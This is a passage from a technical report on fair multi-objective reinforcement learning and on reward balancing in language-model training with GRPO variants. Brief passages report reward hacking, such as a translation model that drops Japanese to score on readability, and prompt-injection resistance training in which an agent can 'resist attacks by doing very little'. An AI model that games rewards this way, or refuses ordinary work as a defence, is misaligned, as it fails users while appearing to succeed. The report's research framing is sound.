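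An agent whose plan includes a lottery must remember the lottery's result as well as its past rewards. In Mark Machina's 1989 example, a mother has one treat and two children, and she prefers tossing a coin to simply choosing a child. The coin picks her daughter. Her son points out that she still prefers a toss to giving his sister the treat, so she should toss again. If she considers only the future, she will never hand over the treat. Machina's solution is that the first toss still counts, because the son has had his chance. An agent that maximises the welfare of average rewards must likewise abide by the result of the lottery it chose at the start.

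### Welfare Q-learning

The algorithm in Fan and colleagues, Welfare Q-learning, aims at average welfare. It stores a list Q(s, a) of estimated future returns, one per component, for every state and action. The agent also keeps a running total of the discounted rewards it has earned so far in the run. At each step t, it does the following:

1. In state s, take the action a with the highest W(total + γᵗ·Q(s, a)), where W is the aggregation rule, or sometimes a random action in order to explore.
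2. Observe the reward r and the next state s′.
3. Find the action a* with the highest W(γ·Q(s′, a*)), ignoring the running total.
4. Move Q(s, a) part of the way towards r + γ·Q(s′, a*).
5. Add γᵗ·r to the running total.

The agent uses its past returns to choose actions but not to predict its later choices. In the example with past returns of (0, 10), step 3 would record a future of (1, 1), although the agent would choose (10, 0). Fan and colleagues describe the table as a lower estimate of what the agent can achieve, with no guarantee that the resulting policy is optimal.

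Step 4 causes a second problem because it averages future returns before the agent applies W. Suppose one action leads to (1, 0) or (0, 1) with equal probability, and another always gives (0.49, 0.49). The table stores about (0.5, 0.5) for the first action, so the agent prefers it. Fan and colleagues wanted to avoid this kind of policy.

They also state that the table converges for any rule W. Their proof requires each update to reduce the difference between any two tables to at most γ times its previous size. This fails when two actions nearly tie. Suppose W is the product, and one table gives (4, 1.01) and (1, 4) for the two actions in the next state, while the other gives (4, 1) and (1.01, 4). The tables differ by only 0.01, but W selects (4, 1.01) from the first and (1.01, 4) from the second, which are 2.99 apart. The algorithm may still converge in practice, but the proof doesn't establish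 that it does.

No fast algorithm is likely to solve the problem exactly. Fan and colleagues prove that, for the Nash rule, even getting arbitrarily close to the best average welfare is computationally intractable in general, including in deterministic environments. In their proof, each state represents an item and each action gives that item to one user, so a near-optimal policy would also solve a problem of dividing indivisible goods that is known to be hard. An efficient method exists for maximizing the Nash product of averages.

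In tests averaged over 50 runs, Welfare Q-learning had the highest Nash score in both simulated worlds. In the first, a taxi served passengers on several routes, each with its own reward component. Optimizing the best weighted sum gave the highest total reward but the lowest Nash score, because no choice of weights led the taxi to earn rewards on every route. A policy that switched between routes at fixed intervals came close to Welfare Q-learning, but only after a search had found the best interval, 227 steps.

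In the second world, the agent gathered gold, gems and swords. The weighted-sum agent neglected swords, but when the researchers raised a sword's value to 50, it gathered swords and ignored gems. The Nash agent collected a similar mix at both sword values. Using the same table without the running total lowered the Nash score in the taxi world, and learning slowed as the number of components grew.

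### Planning with accumulated rewards

Peng and colleagues instead build the past into the state. Let V(s, R, t) be the best average welfare that an agent can reach from state s when it has already earned the list R and has t steps left in a run of T steps. With no steps left, V(s, R, 0) = W(R). Otherwise,

V(s, R, t) = max over a of Σ_{s′} P(s′ | s, a)·V(s′, R + γ^(T−t)·r(s, a), t − 1).

This restores the Bellman recursion, and because W applies only to final totals, chance outcomes enter as average welfare. But R can take a huge number of values. Their algorithm, Reward-Aware Value Iteration (RAVI), makes the calculation manageable by rounding:

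1. Set up a grid of possible totals, with a spacing of α in each component.
2. For every grid point, compute W, the value when no steps are left.
3. Work backwards one step at a time. For each state and grid point, try every action, add its reward to the total, round down to the grid and look up the value already computed for the next step.
4. Store the best action for each combination of state, total and time left.

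If the rule W is smooth, a fine enough grid brings the resulting policy within any chosen error of the best. The running time grows with the square of the number of states and in proportion to the number of actions, but exponentially with the number of components. This does not contradict the hardness result, in which the number of users can grow. When the transition probabilities are unknown, a second algorithm explores until it has learned enough of the environment, then runs RAVI. It has a similar guarantee, but Peng and colleagues did not test it.

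The guarantee can require a very large grid. For the max-min rule with two components, 100 steps and an error of 0.1, the theorem requires α = 0.0005, or about 40 billion grid points per state at the start of the calculation. The main experiments used α = 1 and compared RAVI with Welfare Q-learning and two kinds of policy that switch between components at fixed intervals. The table lists average scores for 100-step runs in a taxi world, using whichever switching policy did better. An equally weighted sum scored 0 in every row.

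| Rule and number of components | RAVI | Welfare Q-learning | Better switching policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash, 2 | 7.56 | 5.34 | 6.41 |
| Nash, 5 | 2.31 | 1.18 | 0 |
| Minimum, 2 | 3.00 | 0.39 | 4.07 |
| Minimum, 3 | 2.00 | 0.09 | 2.03 |
| Minimum, 5 | 1.70 | 0 | 0 |

Peng and colleagues conclude that RAVI generally outperforms the other methods, but on the minimum it lost to a switching policy with two components and, narrowly, with three. An exact solution would score at least as well as any other policy in the same world, so the coarse grid or something else in the implementation must have lowered RAVI's score. Its other results with three components also suggest this, because it scored 5.00 on the Nash rule but only 3.31 on a power rule with an exponent of 0.001, which is almost the same function.

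Another test is closer to a limit on each run. The agent collected resources while enemies damaged it, and its score fell steeply once the damage in a run went above 2. RAVI averaged 3.40, and the next best method averaged 1.44. A designer could enforce a gap limit in the same way, by subtracting a large penalty from the final total whenever a run's gap exceeds ε. If chance alone can create a wide gap, no policy can meet the limit in every run, so the designer would have to allow a small share of exceptions.

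### Can average welfare ensure fairness?

In *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*, Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026) present a method for making a trained agent fairer without retraining it. They argue that maximising average welfare cannot ensure fairness because the welfare function is nonlinear, and conclude that an agent must maximise the welfare of averages instead. But both objectives apply the same nonlinear function, so nonlinearity alone is not a reason to prefer either one.

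For a given policy, average welfare gives a stronger guarantee than the welfare of averages. By Jensen's inequality, a policy with an average welfare of 2 has a welfare of averages of at least 2. But a policy with a welfare of averages of 2 can have a lower average welfare, as the memoryless agent with ten users shows.

Still, Diamond offers a good argument for their conclusion. Suppose every run must give one of two groups 1 and the other nothing. Average welfare is the same whether the agent always favours the same group or alternates. After 1,000 runs, the groups' totals are (1,000, 0) if it always favours the same group and (500, 500) if it alternates. Only the welfare of averages gives the agent a reason to alternate.

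The paper also argues that the best action under its objective depends on the rewards earned so far, so it gives the agent a running total of them. This argument fits average welfare better than the welfare of averages, which an agent can maximise without remembering past rewards if it can randomise. A running total may still help an agent that has to act deterministically, by letting it alternate between the rewards instead of randomising.

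Neither objective guarantees fairness both within runs and across them. A disaster-relief system, for example, may need to treat districts equally over many missions without abandoning any district in a single one. Its designer would have to limit the gap between the districts' average rewards and also set a minimum reward for every district in each mission.

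## How do inequality-averse agents perform in simulated tasks?

An aggregation rule determines which policy is best, but a trained agent may never find that policy. Neural networks only approximate returns, and training can stall before the agent learns to earn reward on every component. Simulated tasks show how close trained agents come to the balance that the best policy would achieve. Most of the tests below use the generalised Gini rule, which gives the largest weight to the lowest return, and the others use rules that penalise losses exponentially.

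### Deep learning with the Gini rule

In 2020, Siddique and colleagues adapted three standard deep learning algorithms to the Gini rule. One was the deep Q-network (DQN), which normally estimates a single future reward for each action. Their version estimates one for each reward component. After a step with rewards r that leads to state s′, the algorithm moves its estimate towards r + γ·Q(s′, a*), where a* is the next action that gives this sum the highest Gini score. The network can't predict the Gini score directly, because the score of the total reward can differ from the sum of the scores at each step. With weights of 2/3 and 1/3, rewards of (3, 0) now and (0, 3) later score 1 each, but their total of (3, 3) scores 3.

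The other two algorithms, A2C and PPO, adjust action probabilities directly, and PPO also limits how much the policy changes in one update. Both use a second network, the critic, to predict returns. The Gini versions repeat three steps:

1. Use the critic to estimate each component's return from the starting states.
2. Assign the Gini weights according to the order of those estimates.
3. Work out which change to the policy would raise each component, and apply the weighted sum of those changes.

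If a different component becomes the lowest, the weights switch.

In the main experiments, each weight was half the one before it. With two components, the weights are 2/3 and 1/3. The larger weight is below the 0.7 needed to select C in the running example, so the agent would choose A. With sixteen components, the lowest return gets half of the total weight and the highest gets about 1/65,535. Siddique and colleagues also tried making each weight a tenth of the one before it, which would lead the agent to choose C.

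| Task | Reward components | What the agent controls | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species conservation | densities of sea otters and abalone | five options, such as introducing otters or preventing poaching | 50 |
| Traffic lights | waiting time on each of four roads, as a penalty | which lanes get a green light | 50 |
| Data centre | bandwidth of each of 16 computers, reduced when queues are long | the bandwidth given to each computer | 20 |

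In all three tasks, the Gini agents had higher Gini scores and a lower coefficient of variation than the same algorithms trained on the plain sum. In the two-species task, the lower of the two densities was also higher. The Gini agents' average performance was lower, including longer average waits at the crossroads, though Siddique and colleagues describe the loss there as limited. The higher Gini scores are unsurprising because the agents were trained on that score. The higher minimum density and lower variation are stronger evidence because neither was the training objective. The experiments included no agent trained with the max-min rule or a gap limit, so they don't show whether the Gini rule is better than those methods.

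The choice of learning algorithm also mattered. The Gini version of DQN did well with two species, but the Gini version of PPO scored highest at the crossroads. Siddique and colleagues suggest that the crossroads task needs random policies, partly because the agent observes only some of the traffic. When traffic patterns changed over the day, the Gini version of PPO again had longer average waits than standard PPO but a much higher Gini score.

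The data centre task shows why equality alone is a poor target. Each computer's reward is its bandwidth multiplied by 1 − 2q, where q is the length of the longest queue in the network. One comparison policy always gave every computer the maximum bandwidth, which makes all the rewards equal by this formula, but it had a lower Gini score than any of the four trained agents.

These agents discount later rewards, although a designer may care about the average reward per step over a very long run. Siddique and colleagues prove that the resulting loss in Gini score is at most

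R·(1 − γ)·(ρ₁ + ρ₂), with ρ = σ/(γ − (1 − γ)σ).

R measures the size of the largest rewards, and σ measures roughly how long a policy takes to settle into its long-run behaviour. The bound has one ρ for the policy that is best with discounting and one for the policy that is best without it. If σ is 10 for both policies, the bound is 0.22R at γ = 0.99 and 0.0002R at γ = 0.99999. At the crossroads, changing γ from 0.99 to 0.99999 made little difference to the score of the Gini version of PPO, so the bound may be pessimistic in practice.

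### One network for many preferences

An agent trained with one set of weights must be retrained if the weights change. In 2026, Siddique and colleagues addressed this with a network that takes the weights as an input. They trained it on many randomly chosen weights, and each recorded experience can be reused with different ones. After training, the network supplies a policy for the weights a user picks. One version uses only the Gini rule, another also keeps track of the rewards earned so far, and a third adds random action choices.

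The researchers compared these with three existing methods, over five runs each. Envelope uses the same network design with a weighted sum, GPI-LS combines policies learned for selected weights, and PCN learns to produce whatever returns the user requests. Besides species conservation, the tasks were gathering gold, gems and less valuable stones on a small grid, and choosing advertisements for a shop with seven products. The table gives the volume covered by the outcomes each method found.

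| Method | Species (×10⁴) | Gathering (×10⁵) | Advertising (×10⁹) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCN | 1.81 | 11.69 | 10.17 |
| GPI-LS | 2.82 | 7.33 | 10.44 |
| Envelope | 2.35 | 17.51 | 10.55 |
| Gini rule only | 2.22 | 16.92 | 10.45 |
| Gini rule with memory | 2.34 | 20.38 | 10.51 |
| Gini rule with memory and random choice | 2.91 | 24.40 | 10.62 |

The full version had the largest volume in every task, but the differences in the advertising task were smaller than the variation between runs. Volume also rewards a wide range of good outcomes, whether or not they are equal. On fairness, Siddique and colleagues report that their methods had the highest Gini scores in all three tasks and generally the lowest spread. The full version had a higher spread in the gathering task because it collected more of its best resource. PCN and GPI-LS had low spread in that task, but they gathered little of anything.

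Users can decide how much equality matters but not whether otters matter more than abalone, because the method sorts the Gini weights from largest to smallest and applies them to ranks rather than to particular components. Preferences of (0.1, 0.9) and (0.9, 0.1) therefore become the same rule, and (0.5, 0.5) becomes the plain average. The researchers used these three settings to test unfamiliar preferences and found that Envelope's species densities were unbalanced, while the new methods' densities were closer together.

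The theory gives limited support for adding both memory and random choice. Siddique and colleagues proved in 2020 that a policy that can randomise needs no memory to maximise the welfare of average rewards. Memory therefore mainly helps learners that choose single actions instead of randomising.

Random choice should help by balancing the average returns, but the update rule in the 2026 paper averages the actions' scores instead of scoring their average returns. An equal mixture of A and B has average returns of (5, 2), which score 3 with weights of 2/3 and 1/3, while averaging the scores of A and B gives only 2.33. The rule therefore does not account for balance that only a mixture can achieve, and the better results of the third version may have another cause, such as better exploration.

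Siddique and colleagues acknowledge that their methods need a fixed list of possible actions and may miss inward-curving parts of the frontier. They also treat each component separately and leave fairness between groups to future work.

### Correcting an agent after training

Sometimes retraining is impractical, for example when one trained agent serves many clients with different ideas of fairness. For such cases, Siddique and colleagues propose leaving the trained policy unchanged and adjusting its action probabilities while it runs:

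1. Let the trained agent act, with occasional random actions, and record its rewards on every component.
2. Train a separate network, called QFair, to predict how much each action will raise the run's final Gini score, given the current state and the rewards earned so far.
3. When the agent is in use, multiply the probability of each action by e^(λ × QFair's score), then rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

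λ sets the strength of the correction, and λ = 0 leaves the agent unchanged. QFair's scores are first standardised across the available actions. Suppose there are two actions, the original agent chooses A 90% of the time and C 10% of the time, and QFair scores C higher. With λ = 1, the agent's probability of choosing A falls to 55%. It would fall just as far if C were only trivially fairer, because two different scores always standardise to −1 and +1, whatever the gap between them.

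QFair cannot introduce an action that the original agent never takes. It also assumes that the original policy resumes after the current action, so it may miss improvements that require several coordinated changes. The paper aims to improve welfare calculated from averages across runs, but the step-by-step gains that QFair predicts add up to the Gini score of a single run, so QFair estimates the average of each run's welfare.

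Siddique and colleagues prove that the original agent's Gini score is at least its total return multiplied by the smallest Gini weight. An agent that earns its whole return on one component gets exactly this minimum score, so the guarantee does not ensure any balance between components.

With the two species, the corrected agents had the lowest spread and the highest minimum populations over 20 runs, even compared with agents trained on the Gini rule from the start. The other tests used a farm with four crops (five runs) and a maze with three types of item (ten runs). The table gives average returns.

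| Agent | Farm: total | Worst crop | Best crop | Maze: total | Worst item | Best item |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 700 | 0.01 | 700 | 290 | 0.03 | 263 |
| PPO, corrected | 804 | 0.03 | 724 | 296 | 0.22 | 208 |
| PPO, Gini-trained | 483 | 52.12 | 203 | 280 | 57.05 | 146 |
| A2C | 600 | 0.01 | 600 | 281 | 0.18 | 201 |
| A2C, corrected | 695 | 0.02 | 625 | 269 | 0.33 | 170 |
| A2C, Gini-trained | 614 | 0.00 | 613 | 257 | 2.79 | 147 |
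| DQN | 530 | 0.09 | 506 | 286 | 0.31 | 231 |
| DQN, corrected | 639 | 0.22 | 574 | 287 | 0.25 | 184 |
| DQN, Gini-trained | 619 | 0.05 | 559 | 286 | 0.24 | 214 |

Siddique and colleagues conclude that the corrected agents are both fair and efficient. On the farm, all three corrected agents were more efficient than the originals, earning more in total, but they were not fair, because the worst crop still earned almost nothing. PPO's coefficient of variation fell from 1.00 to 0.88, on what appears to be a scale from 0 to 1, because the combined return of all crops except the best rose from almost nothing to about 81. But the gap between the best and worst crops widened from 700 to 724, and it widened for A2C and DQN as well. In the maze the gaps narrowed, but the worst item's return stayed below 0.4.

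Only PPO trained on the Gini rule substantially protected the worst component in both tasks. Its total was 31% lower than standard PPO's on the farm but only 3% lower in the maze. The same rule failed with A2C and DQN on the farm, where the worst crop earned at most 0.05. An agent that rarely harvests a crop has little experience of harvesting it to learn from, however much weight the rule gives that crop. A designer therefore has to check the returns on every component after training, because a rule that favours equality does not ensure a balanced result.

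### Loss-averse rules for AI safety

Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas designed a family of rules for agents that have to pursue a goal without causing harm. They wanted losses to count for more than gains, but gains to keep some influence. Their main proposal, SFELLA (split-function exp-log loss aversion), applies this function to each component's value x and adds up the results:

- ln(x + 1) if x is above 0;
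- 1 − e^(−x) otherwise.

If every component starts at zero, a loss of 1 on one component lowers the total SFELLA score by 1.72, and a gain of about 4.6 on another component offsets it. Offsetting a loss of 2 requires a gain of about 594, and offsetting a loss of 3 requires about 194 million. SFELLA is one of four related functions. The last column of the table was calculated for this report from average returns.

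| Rule | Function | Choice in the running example |
|---|---|---|
| SFELLA | as above | (5.67, 1.86) |
| ELA | 1 − e^(−x) | (3.59, 2.75) |
| LELA | x + 1 − e^(−x) | (10, 0) |
| SEBA | x for performance, −x² for alignment | (3.39, 2.83) |

For positive returns, SFELLA makes the same choice as the Nash product with 1 added to each return. ELA is the exponential rule with a steepness of 1, so a gain on one other component, however large, cannot make up for a loss of more than 0.69. LELA adds large gains almost as a plain sum would, so it allows component 2 to fall to zero. SEBA (squared error based alignment) separates a performance component from an alignment component, which measures violations and must never be positive. The example treats component 2 as the alignment component and measures its shortfall from 4, the highest return it can reach.

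Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas tested the rules in four gridworlds from earlier research on avoiding side effects. In two of them, the agent delivers bottles and may drop one when it carries two. It can pick up a dropped bottle in one version, but the bottle breaks in the other. In the third, a box blocks the way, and the agent can push it irreversibly into a corner or take longer to move it reversibly. In the fourth, the agent can walk around a corridor in 10 moves, go through doors in 6 and leave them open, or go through in 8 and close them behind it.

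The agent receives one reward for finishing quickly and another for leaving its surroundings undisturbed. The researchers judge it by a hidden score that also penalises lasting damage, such as a broken bottle. Hiding the score is useful because the agent cannot then do well merely by exploiting it.

Each agent trained for 5,000 episodes and then ran for another 100 without learning. The researchers repeated every test 100 times. They also multiplied either the performance reward or the alignment reward by 0.01, 0.1, 10 or 100. The main baseline was a thresholded ordering, which gives alignment priority until it reaches a set level.

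With the original rewards, the thresholded agent already reached the best possible result after training, so SFELLA could improve only on performance during learning. The improvement was clearest in the breakable bottles task. In some repetitions, the thresholded agent stalled on its main task around episode 2,000 and caught up with SFELLA only around episode 4,000. It stalled because, while it was still exploring, every action that would finish the task carried too much risk. SFELLA always gives some weight to finishing. Better performance during learning matters if mistakes during training do real harm, but much less if training takes place in a simulator.

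In 16 settings with a rescaled alignment reward, SFELLA did better than the thresholded method in 5 and worse in 2, with no clear difference in the other 9. Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas had expected SFELLA's advantage to be greatest when rewards were rescaled, and they acknowledge that the results went against this. One possible reason lies in SFELLA's formula, which turns a one-unit loss into a penalty of 1.72. Multiplying the alignment reward by 10 raises that penalty to about 22,000, and multiplying it by 0.01 lowers it to about 0.01. SFELLA performed poorly when the alignment reward was 100 times larger, and the thresholded method was better overall in the box-pushing world.

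SEBA did worse than the plain sum because the gridworlds broke its assumption about the sign of the alignment reward. This reward was based on changes in the number of violations, so it was positive when an agent repaired damage. SEBA squares the reward, so it penalized a repair worth +1 as much as damage worth −1. We can infer little from this about how SEBA would perform with the rewards it was designed for.

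### Food, drink and gold

Another experiment extends a three-square world created by an earlier researcher, Rolf. At each step on the food square, the agent gains 0.1 food and loses 0.09 drink. At each step on the drink square, it gains 0.02 drink and loses 0.018 food. On the empty square between them, it loses 0.001 of each.

The world is small enough to work out the right behaviour by hand. The food square adds 0.01 to the total per step and the drink square adds 0.002, so an agent that maximises the plain sum stays with the food while its drink stock falls without limit. For both stocks to grow, the agent has to spend between 18 and 22 steps on food for every 100 on drink, even before counting travel. At 20 steps, both grow equally.

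Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas added a square that gives 0.1 gold per step but lowers food by 0.018 and drink by 0.09. To replace what it loses in one step there, the agent needs about 5 steps on food and 28 on drink, so it can collect gold at most about 3% of the time without running down its other stocks. An agent that maximizes the plain sum ignores gold at this reward. If the reward for gold rises above 0.118, that agent switches to collecting gold permanently and meets neither its food nor its drink needs.

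The researchers varied the reward for gold because rules such as ELA hardly respond to gains on a component that is already positive. At a stock of 5, a little more gold is worth about 25 times as much under SFELLA as under ELA. They conclude that SFELLA responds to gains better than earlier rules while remaining strongly averse to losses, and that it can balance at least three objectives.

The experiment doesn't show whether SFELLA would find such a balance in a larger world, where the agent has to learn that drink matters and what it gives up with each choice. Small worlds are more useful for identifying bad rules, because more training won't fix a rule that lets drink run out in a world of three or four squares.

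### Target ranges for needs

Under SFELLA, more food is always better, even for an agent that has plenty. Pihlakas later proposed giving each need a target range, so that both too little and too much count against the agent, and applying diminishing returns to everything else. SEBA already allowed something similar, because an alignment component could measure the distance from a set point, such as an ideal temperature. In the gridworld, food and drink would have target ranges and gold would have diminishing returns. An agent that had met both needs would then have no reason to collect more food, or to exploit flaws in how food is measured, and could collect gold instead.

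Target ranges can also limit the gap between reward components, which no rule that always prefers more reward can guarantee. If two components are both within a shared range of 2 to 4, they differ by at most 2.

But the agent then has no reason to prefer one outcome inside the range to another. In the running example, the range includes both C and the mixture of A and B that averages (3, 2.8), although C dominates that mixture. The agent would need a second rule to choose among the outcomes in the range. Maximising the total, for example, would give (4, 2.57).

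The designer must also know which ranges are achievable. No policy can bring both components between 4 and 6. If the agent minimises the sum of the squared shortfalls, it ends at about (3.48, 2.79), with both components below 4 but neither neglected.

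## How are competing rewards kept in balance when language models are trained?

Developers often train a language model on several rewards at once, such as one for a correct answer, one for following a required format and one for brevity. A run here is a single answer to a prompt, so the return on a component is its average reward over prompts and answers. Most recent methods for balancing these rewards modify Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm that repeats four steps:

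1. The model writes a group of answers to the same prompt.
2. The reward functions score every answer, and the algorithm adds up each answer's scores to get a total, R.
3. The algorithm turns each total into an *advantage*, (R − mean of R)/(standard deviation of R), using the mean and standard deviation of the group.
4. An update makes answers with positive advantages more likely and answers with negative advantages less likely, with limits on how far the policy can move.

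If a group contains one answer for each action in the running example, the totals are 10, 4 and 6. The advantages are 1.34 for A, −1.07 for B and −0.27 for C, so the update favours A.

### The reward that varies most dominates

Adding the rewards before normalizing them gives the most influence to whichever reward varies most within the group. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) measures influence as the correlation between a reward component and the advantage. For uncorrelated components in a very large group, this equals σ_k/σ, where σ_k is the standard deviation of component k and σ is that of the total reward. If two such components have standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98, so the first component has little effect on training.

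A reward may vary a lot because of its units or noise, but neither makes it important. In a simple test with 50 actions, Ichihara and colleagues used three rewards with very different amounts of noise, and GRPO learned the two less noisy rewards slowly or not at all. But all three rewards ranked the actions the same way on average, so the test shows that noise slows learning, not that one component gains at another's expense.

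Their translation tests show that training can improve one reward at the expense of another. They trained small open models to translate English into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. With GRPO, the readability score of a Llama model with 3 billion parameters rose from 0.67 to 0.90, but its accuracy score fell from 0.65 to 0.60. In one example, the model simplified the English sentence without using any Japanese and scored 0.99 for readability. When the target language was Chinese, 68.7% of the trained model's outputs were not in Chinese, compared with 14.7% before training.

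### Normalising each reward separately

Ichihara and colleagues normalise the rewards before adding them:

advantage = Σ_k (r_k − mean of r_k)/(standard deviation of r_k).

When the K reward components are uncorrelated, each now has a correlation of 1/√K with the advantage, whatever its units. In the Chinese task, this reduced the share of outputs in the wrong language to 5.6%. In the Japanese task, another language model preferred the new Llama model's translations to the untrained model's in 68.8% of comparisons. The GRPO-trained model won 35.6% of its comparisons.

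Two further tests suggest that the scale of the rewards was the main problem. In the first, fixing each reward's mean and standard deviation in advance also prevented the model from neglecting accuracy. In the second, GRPO's share of wrong-language outputs fell to 1.2% when a large penalty was added for text that wasn't in Chinese, lower than the new method's share without the penalty.

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses the same separate normalisation, then normalises the sums again over the whole training batch so that adding rewards doesn't make the updates larger. Liu, Dong and colleagues argue that GRPO loses information. For a group of two answers scored on two yes-or-no rewards, GRPO gives the totals (0, 1), (0, 2) and (1, 2) the same advantages, −0.71 and 0.71. GDPO still gives ±0.71 for (0, 1) but gives ±1.41 for (0, 2), so an answer that earns both rewards has a stronger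 effect on the model.

GDPO normalises each reward separately, so it can separate answers with equal totals when there are more than two rewards or the rewards are continuous. Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) prove in *BalCapRL* that GRPO cannot. Liu and colleagues also say that GDPO can separate such answers, but their example does not show it. Three answers earn (1, 1, 0) on the first reward and (0, 0, 1) on the second, so the normalised scores cancel and every advantage is zero. The same happens with any two yes-or-no rewards when every answer earns exactly one of them. Whether failing to separate such answers is a defect depends on the goal, because a plain sum is supposed to treat answers with equal totals as equally good.

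One experiment compared the two methods on calling software tools, with one reward for the right call and one for the right format. Averaged over five training runs of a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, GDPO reached 32.8% accuracy and 80.7% correct formatting, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% for GRPO. With a simpler remedy, dropping the division by the standard deviation, the model produced no correctly formatted answers.

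### Equal influence does not produce equal returns

Normalising each component separately gives the components equal influence on the update, but it doesn't compare the returns they have reached. Suppose a model chooses A 90% of the time and C otherwise, so its returns are (9.3, 0.3). In any group that contains both, A is as many standard deviations above C on component 1 as it is below C on component 2. With equal weights, the normalised scores cancel, all the advantages are zero, and the gap stays at 9. With unequal weights, the updates push the model until it always chooses A or always chooses C.

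It follows from a theorem by Ichihara and colleagues that when two reward components have a correlation of ρ, each has a correlation of √((1 + ρ)/2) with the advantage. This is 0.71 when the components are uncorrelated and 0 when they are exactly opposed.

Ichihara and colleagues trained models to follow instructions using a reward model that tends to prefer long answers and a second reward for staying close to a reference length. GRPO raised a Qwen model's reward-model score from 5.55 to 5.81 but lowered its length score from 0.42 to 0.36. When each reward was normalised separately, the scores hardly changed, ending at 5.51 and 0.44. Ichihara and colleagues consider this the right behaviour when both rewards matter and conflict, but separate normalisation might also keep a model unbalanced if it starts that way.

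Some reward components are also easier for a model to improve on than others. Liu and colleagues trained models to solve maths problems correctly within 4,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). In the training run they describe in most detail, the length reward came close to its maximum within about 100 steps under both GRPO and GDPO, while correctness fell at first. The table gives results for a 7-billion-parameter model on AIME, a difficult maths competition.

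| Training | Correct answers | Answers over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, length rewarded only if correct | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, length rewarded only if correct | 57.7% | 12.3% |

Both methods made answers much shorter, but with the ordinary length reward they also left the model less accurate than before training. Reducing the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how many answers were too long, and only a weight of 0.25 made a clear difference. Rewarding brevity only in correct answers worked better. This resembles a fixed priority, since the model has to achieve correctness, the harder goal, before brevity, the easier one, counts.

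Ye and colleagues use a similar condition to train models to describe images. Their reward for good writing counts only if the description's length is within a set range of a reference description's. When they also normalised the rewards separately, a model with 3 billion parameters improved on all three external tests. A rival model improved more on the test of answering questions from the descriptions (by 12.6 points against 5.0), but lost 16.6 points on the test in which judges compare descriptions directly.

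### Correcting for correlation

Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, keep the summed reward and change only what the algorithm divides it by. The variance of a sum is the sum of all the covariances between its parts, so GRPO divides by

√(Σ_l Σ_m σ_l·σ_m·ρ_lm),

where ρ_lm is the correlation between components l and m, and ρ_ll = 1. In their example with three rewards, the third varies so much that its own variance makes up 91% of the sum under the root. CorrGRPO leaves out the standard deviations and divides by √(Σ_l Σ_m ρ_lm), so the divisor depends on how the rewards move together and not on their units. The summed reward that it divides keeps its units, however, so doubling every reward doubles every advantage.

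In that example, the divisor falls from 3.94 to 2.32, so all the advantages become 1.7 times as large but keep their order and signs. Hu and colleagues prove that, for each prompt, the reward-driven part of the update keeps the same direction as under GRPO. A reward with a large scale therefore dominates that direction as much as before, and CorrGRPO changes only how much each prompt contributes to the update.

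The running example also shows a weakness when a group contains only A and C. The correlation between the components is then −1, and the correlations sum to zero. Only a small constant, added for numerical stability, keeps the divisor above zero, so the advantages become huge and push the model towards A.

Hu and colleagues nevertheless report better results than GRPO on most measures, with models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. In a coding experiment with seven rewards, their 7-billion-parameter model solved an average of 51.5% of problems across four benchmarks, compared with 48.9% for GDPO and 47.3% for GRPO. The gains were uneven across components. On one benchmark, 80.7% of the model's programs ran without errors, no more than before training, compared with 85.5% for GRPO.

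Another test rewarded agents for completing a user's task and for resisting malicious instructions hidden in the data they read. An agent can resist attacks by doing very little. On a benchmark not used in training, a 7-billion-parameter model completed 64.8% of attack-free tasks before training, 30.0% after GRPO and 59.8% after CorrGRPO. On a second benchmark, attacks succeeded 36.2% of the time before training, 13.5% after GRPO and 6.2% after CorrGRPO. Both methods update the model in the same direction for each prompt, so the improvement over GRPO must come from the sizes of the updates and their effects over the course of training. Hu and colleagues suggest that CorrGRPO helps partly by preserving more randomness in the model's answers, which lets the model keep exploring.

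### Weights that change during training

Other methods adjust the reward weights as the model learns. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) propose two such methods in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, and test them on maths problems with rewards for accuracy, conciseness and clarity.

The first method keeps the designer's weights but multiplies the total reward by 0.5 + 1.5·tanh(ΔHV), where ΔHV is how much the latest version of the model adds to the volume covered by the best outcomes so far. This rewards the model for expanding that volume but doesn't shift weight between components. In standard GRPO, the common factor should cancel when the algorithm divides by the group's standard deviation, so the mixed differences that Lu and colleagues report for GRPO may just be variation between runs.

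The second method does change the relative weights. Let g_k be the gradient of component k, the direction of change in the model's parameters that raises the component fastest. The algorithm computes the influence I_k = g_k·(g₁ + … + g_K) and then sets

new w_k ∝ w_k·exp(ηI_k/μ),

where η is a step size and μ slows the change. A component gains weight if its gradient is large and if improving it also helps the others. In the maths tests, the weight on conciseness soon fell to about 0.2, and most of the difference went to accuracy, which the model learned more slowly. With GRPO, this gave about the same accuracy as fixed weights (0.836 against 0.830 to 0.836) with shorter answers, at 650 tokens instead of 831 to 861.

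But when components conflict, the second method can take weight away from the component that is behind. Between C and A, component 1 rises by 7 while component 2 falls by 3, so their gradients are in the ratio 7 to −3 and sum to 4. The influences are then in the ratio 28 to −12, so weight moves from component 2 to component 1, which is already ahead.

He, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *SAW*, set the weights from each reward's coefficient of variation (CV), the standard deviation divided by the mean, over the current batch:

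w_k = CV_k/(CV₁ + … + CV_K).

The reasoning behind SAW is that a reward the model has mastered varies little, and that the remaining variation is mostly noise. For a yes-or-no reward that the model earns with probability p, the coefficient of variation (CV) is √((1 − p)/p), which is 0.33 at 90% and 3 at 10%, so the harder reward gets nine times the weight. MO-GRPO treats high variation as a source of unfair influence, whereas SAW treats high variation relative to the mean as a sign that there is more to learn.

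Combined with GDPO, SAW comes close to maximising the Nash product of the average returns. GDPO divides a component's deviation from its mean by the standard deviation, and SAW's weight is proportional to the standard deviation divided by the mean. The standard deviations cancel if they are the same in each group as in the whole batch, which leaves

(r_k − mean of r_k)/(mean of r_k).

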